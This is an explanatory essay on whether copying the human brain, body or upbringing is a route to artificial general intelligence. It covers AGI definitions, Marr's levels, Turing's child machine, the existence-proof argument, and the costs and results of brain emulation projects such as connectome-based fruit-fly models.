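# Copying the human brain and body as a route to artificial general intelligence

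## What copying human intelligence could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Humans are the only undisputed example of such an intelligence, and some researchers conclude that the surest way to build another is to copy the brain's wiring, its way of learning, or the body and childhood that supply its experience. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, calls the brain an existence proof, meaning a real example that shows such intelligence is possible. Other researchers think that machines can reach the same abilities in a different way. They point to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text and were not designed as models of a brain.

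### Defining AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do almost any job that otherwise needs a human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Unlike Gubrud's, the definition in that book does not mention people. It requires some self-understanding, some self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built.

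Most later definitions take the same approach as Gubrud's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the proficiency of its thinking. It divides thinking into ten abilities, such as on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score, and adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though their list is somewhat different, and propose comparing a machine's scores with the range of scores from a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform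 humans at most economically valuable work".

"Human-level" is an imprecise standard because people differ so much in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase has no well-defined reference point and amounts to a sociological comparison. Picking a population, as the two testing schemes do, makes the comparison possible, but the choice of population and tasks is still a convention.

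A more radical objection is that human intelligence isn't general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world, and that we call ourselves general because we cannot see our blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, who plays badly by the standard of an ordinary computer program. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. This disagreement matters much less if AGI means the human range of abilities, but a faithful copy of a person would still have human limitations.

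These definitions mostly leave the body out. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an earlier review of nine definitions similarly concluded that physical abilities make a system more general, but that a system can be general without them. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a test that requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Under the more common definitions, a machine without a body can count as AGI, but they do not address whether a machine needs a body to reach that level.

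### Marr's three levels

To copy something, one has to decide what the copy and the original should have in common. Researchers still describe this choice using terms from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision by the British neuroscientist David Marr (1982). Marr held that to fully understand an information-processing device, one must be able to describe it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

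At the level of computational theory, one explains what a device computes and why. A cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

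The level of representation and algorithm covers how a device does its task. A cash register might add Arabic numerals by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying whenever a sum exceeds 9. Using binary numerals would change the details of the procedure but not the totals.

The hardware level is whatever physically carries out the procedure, such as metal wheels, transistors, or a child with a pencil. Marr remarks that the child and the cash register may well use the same algorithm, despite the physical difference between neurons and wires.

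The levels constrain one another only loosely, and there is a wide choice at each, but a method that is efficient in one material can be inefficient in another. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells because living fibres grow one by one in three dimensions, whereas the engineers of Marr's day laid wires more or less flat.

Marr came to this view after being disappointed by his own earlier work. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory device for learning movements. He later wrote that even if the theory was right, no one could use it to program a mechanical arm. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. This is a strong argument against expecting to *understand* intelligence from its wiring, but a weaker one against copying the wiring,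 since a person can photocopy a page accurately without being able to read the language it is written in.

### Four positions

People who want to copy the brain's wiring aim for brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's neurons and connections closely enough to behave as it does for the same reasons. They start from a description of Marr's hardware level, since the model runs on chips and contains no cells. They hope that copying the wiring will also reproduce the algorithm and the abilities, even if nobody understands how they work. Max Schons, who led a report on the state of the field, says in a 2026 article from the Allen Institute in Seattle that LLMs are brain simulators in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour. They are not emulations, because they do not use the brain's architecture to do it.

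Others would copy the brain's algorithm but not its wiring. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles or learning methods from the brain. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, points out that today's neural networks began this way: they have units that pass signals on, a non-linear response in each unit, many layers, and connections whose strengths change with learning. Etter wants to borrow more, particularly from the way living synapses (the junctions between neurons) change. This is difficult because neuroscientists do not yet know the precise rule that synapses follow.

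Embodied AI senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated, and learns from the results. It mostly copies the human situation, including eyes and hands, objects that fall when dropped, and adults who point at things and name them. Copying the body and upbringing does not fit neatly into any of Marr's levels, but it may belong with the computational theory, because a body and its surroundings determine which problems a mind has to solve and leave the method open. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed neuroscience, AGI and brain-like hardware together, list joining language with sensing and movement among four critical challenges.

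Finally, one can copy only the top level. Human abilities then serve as a specification, which the machine may meet by any method and in any material that works. Burnell and colleagues, citing Marr, take this approach in their tests. They measure what a system accomplishes and stay agnostic about how it does so. Someone can choose to measure systems this way and still think the brain is a good source of ideas.

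An engineer can combine these positions, for example by putting a brain-inspired learning method into a robot. But evidence for one position often has no bearing on another. When an LLM writes a competent essay, it shows that writing essays does not require biological neurons. To learn whether the LLM's method resembles the brain's, researchers have to examine how both work internally.

### How a brain and a language model learn

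A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, but both numbers are rough estimates. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces the neuron count to a 2009 study of four men's brains. With a sample that small, the true average for men could be between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women puts theirs between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only about 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of the work of perception, language and planning. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's power use as 15 to 25 watts.

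Each neuron receives signals from thousands of others across its synapses. Some signals push it towards firing and others hold it back. If the push is strong enough, the neuron sends out a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. Learning changes the strength of the synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb gave an early account of how this happens. As Shankar and colleagues summarise it, when one cell repeatedly takes part in making another fire, it becomes more effective at doing so. Hebb's idea is only part of the full rule, which is still unknown. A brain has no separate period for learning. The synapses a person uses to do a task can change during the task, from infancy to old age.

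An LLM also consists of simple units with adjustable connections between them, but its units do arithmetic and its connections are numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a word or part of one). If it gave the actual next fragment probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. This is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors.

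A procedure with the name of backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates, for every weight *w*, how a small change in it would alter the error *L*. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. Nobody tells the network any grammar, geography or arithmetic, but all of these help to predict text, and it picks up a good deal of each.

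The model then goes through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trying actions and getting rewards for good results. It writes whole answers to problems, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. After that, the engineers usually stop changing the weights and release the model.

When an LLM is being used, it can work with anything in its current input, including a long conversation or notes it saved earlier, but none of this changes its weights. When a person learns a new colleague's name, their brain changes slightly. An LLM given the same name keeps the same weights, so it can produce the name later only if the name is in its input again. Etter considers this separation between training and use one of the features of backpropagation that are unlikely to occur in a brain.

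### Turing's two routes and the child machine

The argument over how much of a person to copy is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, suggested in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory near London that one could take a whole man and replace his parts with machinery. The machine would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and mechanical hands, all controlled by an electronic brain. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would put the public at some risk, and it would still have no first-hand experience of food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

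Turing preferred to start with a brain more or less without a body, with sight, speech and hearing at most, and to look for subjects it could work on. His candidates were games such as chess, the learning and translation of languages, cryptography, and mathematics. Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, since it is the most human of these activities, but he doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and moving about. He was too pessimistic about this, as the first LLMs learned to write fluent English from text alone.

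In 1950 Turing returned to the problem, this time as a programming task. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, which meant passing for a person in typed conversation. At his own working speed, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it.

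Turing's proposal relies on the hope that a newborn's brain has little built into it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that is right, the program could be short, but not if evolution has already built a lot into the brain. Turing expected the experimenter to build a child machine, try to teach it, change it and try again. This process resembles evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy, while natural evolution depends on chance mutations.

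Teaching would include rewards and punishments, which make the behaviour that led up to them more or less likely. Turing had tried this on a simple machine, with modest success. But a reward carries very little information, and a pupil who had to learn a poem that way would be punished many times, so the teacher would also need a language in which to give instructions. Turing was willing to copy a child's upbringing without most of the child's body. He thought the machine could do without legs, and perhaps without eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

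At the end of his 1950 paper, Turing suggests two ways to begin building an intelligent machine. One is to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other is to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

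## The argument from the only known example

Turing's electronic man and his child machine both start from a human original. So do later proposals to copy the brain or the body, and the reasoning behind them is short enough to set out in full:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. A person's intelligence comes from physical processes, and a machine could carry out processes that do the same work.
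3. Nothing else that we know of has general intelligence.
4. Of all the machines that someone could build, very few would have it.
5. When few designs work, a search near a working design is more likely to succeed than a search elsewhere.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to build general intelligence should copy people.

Researchers who reason this way reach three conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that a machine with general intelligence is possible, which requires only the first two premises. A stronger one is that the brain, or the whole person, is a good guide for engineers trying to build such a machine, which requires all five. The strongest is that only a brain-like or embodied machine can have general intelligence. This requires a sixth premise, that no other kind of design works.

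Even the modest conclusion assumes that a computer can do what living matter does, because the existence of people shows only that living matter can be intelligent. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, Hassabis describes the limits of what an ordinary computer can model as an open question, though he suspects they are wide.

### Who draws which conclusion

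Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI researchers should use the brain as a guide because the space of possible solutions is "vast and likely only very sparsely populated" and the brain is "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". The brain can suggest new algorithms and help a laboratory decide which existing ones to keep working on. If an algorithm performs disappointingly but is central to how the brain works, more engineering effort is probably worthwhile. Yet they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", because an engineer only cares about what works. Of Marr's three levels of analysis, they want to draw on the computational and algorithmic levels, and consider the hardware level less relevant. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*,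 made the bolder prediction that neuroscience would become indispensable for unsolved problems such as efficient learning and imagination.

In the 2026 conversation, Hassabis uses the brain mainly as a standard for judging AI systems. He still calls it "the only existence proof that we know of so far", and he thinks nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it can do everything the brain can. One of his tests is whether a system whose knowledge stops in 1910 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He has no doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include LLMs, will be "the backbone of any future AGI system", although a few more breakthroughs may be necessary. So a leading proponent of the existence-proof argument expects AGI to be built on systems that nobody designed as models of a brain.

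The Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, applies the argument to efficiency. In *Neuro-AI*, a description of its research, it says that we have "living proof of a more sophisticated, high-efficiency path to intelligence", and it hopes to find the algorithmic principles behind that path. Hassabis made a similar point in New Delhi in 2026, saying that the brain "doesn't need the entire internet to learn", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, roughly as much electricity as a European household uses in one year. This one example is enough to prove that general intelligence is possible with that much energy, at least in living tissue. A less efficient machine might also achieve it by using more energy.

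Zeng Yi makes a much stronger claim. He directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is building BrainCog, a general AI platform based on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as neurons do. In a 2022 statement translated in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), he says his team firmly believes that "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain and ...", along with the mechanisms of natural evolution, can we achieve AI that is "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". Read literally, this means another design could be just as intelligent but less beneficial. On BrainCog's website, Zeng says his long-term goal is to build artificial brains with human-level intelligence or more. Hannas and colleagues also translate the views of Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese AI company Zhipu. Tang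 thinks that a machine's mechanism need not match the brain's, but that studying the brain may still inspire AGI.

Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence", as translated by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *China's Embodied AI*. His claim is about how AI can keep advancing, and someone could accept it without believing that AGI needs a body. Hannas, Chang and colleagues also caution that embodiment by itself will not automatically lead to AGI.

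Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, come closer to saying that AGI needs a body. They write that researchers widely recognise embodied AI either as "an essential pathway to achieving AGI" or as something that "should even form part of AGI's definition itself". They cite others for this view but do not argue for it. They do mention that the body is indispensable to human cognition, but even if true, this is a fact about humans. Putting the body into the definition of AGI would make the claim true by stipulation, and we would learn nothing about minds. Their own terms also leave room for AGI without a body, since they define embodied AGI as the overlap between AGI and embodied AI and compare its highest level to a "textual AGI".

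Other advocates of embodiment are more cautious. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) proposes it as the next fundamental step towards AGI, and *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) describes it as "one of the most viable pathways". Both treat the human body as a guide.

### Why one example cannot rule out others

A single working example settles that something is possible. It has almost no bearing on whether other designs would work. Suppose that either only brains in bodies can have general intelligence, or many kinds of machine can have it but evolution builds only with living cells. Let *E* be the observation that the first known general intelligence is an animal with a brain. By Bayes' rule,

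P(only brains | *E*) / P(many designs | *E*) = [P(*E* | only brains) / P(*E* | many designs)] × [P(only brains) / P(many designs)]

*E* is practically certain under either hypothesis, because until recently only evolution produced minds. The first fraction on the right is therefore about 1, and the observation barely changes the odds. A record of serious attempts with other designs could change them, so it matters a great deal whether LLMs count as a second example.

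Chemists were once in a similar position with urea, a compound in urine. Living bodies were its only known source until 1828, when Friedrich Wöhler made it in a laboratory without using a kidney.

Some arguments for studying the brain assume the point in dispute. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* treats it as common ground that intelligence requires a brain, and reasons that anyone who accepts this must study the brain to understand any intelligence, including artificial intelligence. Someone who doubts that AGI has to be brain-like will reject the premise.

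Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that what we want from an intelligent machine matches human abilities so closely that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He notes that a plane flies faster than a bird but cannot dive into the water for a fish. Goldfeder and colleagues also hold that human intelligence is specialised, but they conclude that AI should specialise in its own way.

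Zador is right only if human abilities determine the structure behind them much more tightly than Marr thought. Some of Zador's evidence is also out of date. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. LLMs have since become fluent in language and good at many kinds of reasoning, with an architecture that only loosely resembles the brain's. Zador could reply that LLMs are neural networks and so already have a brain-like structure, but then "structured similarly" means little more than having many simple units with adjustable connections, which gives engineers no reason to copy anything else. His remaining examples are physical skills, such as building a nest or loading a dishwasher, which the more common definitions of AGI leave out.

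### Which features to copy

Engineers who decide to copy people still have to choose what to copy. Human intelligence comes with neurons, hormones, sleep, hands, a long childhood, language, schools and other people. With only one example, there is little opportunity to remove these one at a time and see which losses matter. Helen Keller's education suggests that sight and hearing are not essential, but she still had touch, a moving body and a devoted teacher.

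As a result, researchers pick out different features of the same example. Hassabis and his co-authors focus on the algorithms, while Wang and Sun focus on the body. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, two senior scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom Hannas and colleagues discuss, emphasise the brain's many types of neuron, its selective connections and its division into modules. Researchers also disagree about where the intelligent system ends. *The Neuroscience of Spatial Navigation and the Relationship to Artificial Intelligence* notes that some define intelligence as the coordination of brain, body and environment, while others think it could exist without an environment.

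Some features of the brain may have little to do with intelligence. Fakhar and Astle, whose argument appears in *Mind versus machine*, warn that duplicating the brain's connections "risks copying its irrelevant compromises". For example, brains have to trade performance against energy use. *Mind versus machine* answers that such a compromise may be the best one available to a living thing. That may well be true, but a computer in a data centre has a different energy budget, so its best compromise could be different. The same problem affects the advice to persist with algorithms that the brain uses, since an algorithm may be central to the brain because it suits slow, noisy cells with little energy.

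Culture is especially hard to separate from the brain. Hassabis finds it incredible that minds evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method, jets and computers, and he credits the brain's architecture. But our species is a few hundred thousand years old, and modern science began only a few hundred years ago. People had much the same brains for nearly all of the time before that, while the knowledge they could pass on grew, first through speech and later through writing. A brain without that inherited knowledge lacks some of what definitions of AGI require. On this view, a company that trains a network on human writing is also copying part of the human example.

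### Searching near a known solution

The best reply to the doubts above is that starting from the brain could shorten the search for a working design. If a fraction *f* of all possible designs works, an engineer who picks designs at random will need about 1/*f* attempts on average. If a larger fraction *g* works among designs that resemble the brain, a search limited to those designs will take about 1/*g* attempts. For illustration, if *f* is one in a trillion and *g* is one in ten thousand, starting from the brain reduces the average number of attempts by a factor of 100 million. The engineer doesn't have to believe that the brain is the only solution or know exactly why it works.

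*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* reaches a similar conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. No method of searching for solutions beats any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. A method can do well on some problems only by making assumptions that fit them, and it then does worse on the rest. Since people learn so much from so little data, their brains must make assumptions that suit the problems people face, and engineers should find out what those are. This is a good reason to study the brain, but the theorem gives no reason to think that only the brain's assumptions would suit those problems.

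How much time the brain saves depends on whether working designs cluster around it, and on knowing which features make a design "near" it. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because nobody builds AI that way. Training moves a network's weights in whatever direction lowers the error. Hassabis's own work shows how far a guided search can go. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and DeepMind's AlphaFold finds approximately the right one by learning which small part of that space to search. It learned this from about 150,000 structures that biologists had already worked out, which Hassabis says was just about enough. Those known solutions were clearly valuable, but anyone searching for AGI near a known solution has only one to work from.

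### Birds and octopuses

Nobody has measured how rare working designs are. Hassabis and his co-authors wrote only that they are "likely" to be sparse. Complex cognition has evolved more than once in animals, in brains with very different layouts, which is some evidence that working designs are not so rare.

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. Mammals later evolved the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cerebral cortex, and birds did not. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs, and scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams, but the part that corresponds to our cortex contains more than a billion neurons, about as many as the cortex of some monkeys.

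Octopuses are much more distant relatives. The last ancestor they shared with us lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a small, worm-like animal with a simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and it can open jars, solve mazes and learn to tell shapes apart. Yet most octopuses live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so she cannot teach her young.

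These animals make it unlikely that complex cognition needs a neocortex, which counts against a strict reading of Zeng's claim. They also suggest that working designs are less rare than a single example would imply. But researchers who traced nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls found them crossing at right angles, much like the layers and columns of the mammalian cortex. If separate lineages keep arriving at similar circuits, there may be only a few good designs. In that case, the features that crows and humans share but evolved separately would be a better guide than the human brain alone.

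Crows and octopuses do not have general intelligence in the human sense, so humans are still the only example of it that evolution has produced. Birds, octopuses and humans also inherited neurons and synapses from their common ancestor, so none of them is a test of a different material. Natural selection could not have produced a mind without a body, because an animal needs a body to eat and reproduce, so the absence of such minds in nature is no evidence that engineers cannot build one.

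## Emulating a brain neuron by neuron

The idea behind brain emulation is that engineers who cannot tell which features of the brain matter could try to copy as many as possible. A faithful enough copy should think and learn as the original does, even if its builders have no theory of intelligence.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation compares emulating a brain to emulating the Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. An emulator lets a modern machine run the old software unchanged. An engineer who writes one has to reproduce the old computer's instructions and timing, but doesn't have to understand the games it runs.

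The same reasoning works for a brain if what a neuron does next depends only on its present state and on the signals and chemicals that reach it:

*xᵢ*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*(*t*), inputs to neuron *i* at time *t*)

Here *xᵢ* is the state of neuron *i*, including the strengths of its synapses, and *fᵢ* is the rule it follows. Given the starting states, the connections and the rules, a computer can calculate the state of the whole brain a moment later, then repeat the calculation for each later moment. The equation has no separate terms for memory, language or planning. But if people have these abilities because of what their neurons do, an accurate model should have them too, so its builders need a good theory of how neurons work but don't need a theory of the mind.

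The hard part is knowing how closely the model must copy the brain. Perhaps it must also include hormones, individual proteins, or the glial cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that only experiments can settle this. They also explain why matching a person's behaviour is not enough. An LLM trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something. An emulation would have the person's memory of the event, or would lack it for the same reason the person does.

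### The steps of the 2008 roadmap

In May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a workshop on emulating the human brain. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), a notice of the event, describes emulation as a formidable problem with "a well-defined goal" that engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) presents a roadmap whose main steps are to scan a brain, interpret the scan, simulate the result and give it a body.

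Researchers currently have to destroy a brain to scan it in enough detail. They preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses.

Next, software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. To turn the map into a working model, researchers also need to know how strong each synapse is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so much of this information is missing from the images.

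The simulation then updates every neuron many times a second. Its neurons can be simple units that add up inputs and fire, or detailed models with branches and ion channels. For the emulation to learn, its synapses must also change as living ones do.

An emulated brain also needs a body to move and surroundings to sense. The body could be simulated in a virtual world, or it could be a robot in the real one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation could run briefly without a complete body, but that a lasting emulation of a person would need full abilities to sense and communicate.

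Zanichelli and colleagues put equal weight on recording living brains. Researchers need those recordings to set the model parameters that don't show up in a dead brain, and to check whether the finished model's internal activity is correct.

### Why data is the bottleneck

Mapping a brain's wiring has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first connectome, of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron at today's prices. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also larger and harder to trace. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check one fruit fly neuron and can need 40 hours or more for one from a mouse.

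In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the images for a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and that human checking would add $7–21 billion. The work could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done for about $100 million in five years, although elsewhere in the same article he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He credits three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that neighbours appear in different colours. Finally, PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Schons's figures are forecasts, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods.

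Schons multiplies by a thousand to estimate the cost of a human connectome, and gets about $100 billion for the first and tens of billions for each one after it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the project's findings, also uses $100 billion as the budget at which a human connectome becomes feasible, and $1 billion for a mouse connectome.

Recording is much further behind, as the figures from Zanichelli and colleagues show:

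| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Largest share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Complete | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 1% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 100 neurons from one probe |

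The recordings are also slow. The one that reached a million mouse neurons took two images a second, while a neuron's pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. The method makes active cells glow, but brain tissue scatters light so much that microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. They conclude that, for mammals, researchers will have to learn to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. They propose working out how to do this in flies and fish, where researchers can check the predictions.

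Critics of emulation often point out that there is still no faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, even though its connectome has been available since 1986. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it bends into complicated shapes and swings its head too quickly for tracking software. That is a fair explanation, but it implies that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate even the worm's 302 neurons.

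Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of natural speed. They based the connections on an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons, and gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. So a computer can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody has the data to make that network a copy of a real brain.

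### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made him a leader of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about a billion euros and the same ultimate aim. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 saying the project was too narrow and badly run. Markram lost his leading role, and the project shifted towards building shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, brain-like computers and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain that thinks.

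Blue Brain's most important late model covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had no connectome for this tissue, so they placed computer-generated neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the model with reproducing several laboratory results, including the cortex's response to a touch on the whiskers. They also report neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that its wiring is only statistically realistic.

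A deeper problem is that different combinations of settings can produce much the same activity in a neural circuit, so a model can match a recording for the wrong reasons and then fail in a situation nobody tested. Blue Brain's failure to produce a human brain shows what happens when a model has far more adjustable settings than there are measurements to fix them, but it doesn't show that emulation is impossible.

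### A fruit fly's brain in a computer

The fruit fly is a much better test, because its brain has only about 140,000 neurons and researchers have mapped all of them. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of nearly the whole adult brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. (Shiu is also an author of the 2025 report, which is the source for the details here.)

The model treats every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Each unit has a voltage that inputs push up or down and that otherwise drifts back to its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the unit fires a pulse and resets. The effect of one neuron on another is

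*w* = *s* × *n* × *W*

where *n* is the number of synapses between them in the connectome, *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits, and *W* is the strength of a single synapse. The team predicted the signs from the chemical that each neuron probably releases. *W* has the same value throughout the brain, and it was the only number they fitted. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

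The team then simulated the circuits for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. They switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. In the model, a little-understood group of taste neurons also inhibited feeding, which experiments supported. The model had only one fitted number for 50 million synapses, so the team had little room to tune it to match the experiments. The agreement is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram contains much of the information needed to predict what a circuit does.

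But these are two short, well-studied reflexes, and the team had used one of them to set *W*. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, while many living neurons fire all the time. The model also leaves out learning, most of the effects of brain chemistry, and the direct electrical links between some neurons.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the project more modestly as an integration of existing models.

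The brain is the 2024 model, so its connections come from the connectome. Eon added a second published model that covers the part of the visual system that detects motion. Its wiring also comes from a connectome, but its builders trained the remaining settings on film clips. Eon feeds this model's activity into the main one but describes it as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

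The body comes from NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers based on an X-ray scan. A living fly has a nerve cord, roughly equivalent to our spinal cord, that turns commands from the brain into coordinated steps. Eon's fly has no model of the nerve cord, so separate controllers turn the commands into leg movements. These controllers learned to walk by imitating real flies.

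Eon chose the links between brain and body by hand. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and virtual sugar activates taste neurons. In the other direction, the software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and another, oDN1, controls forward speed. Experiments on real flies support the general role of each of these neurons. But Eon had to decide how much a given amount of firing should turn the fly, and it calls some of these choices arbitrary.

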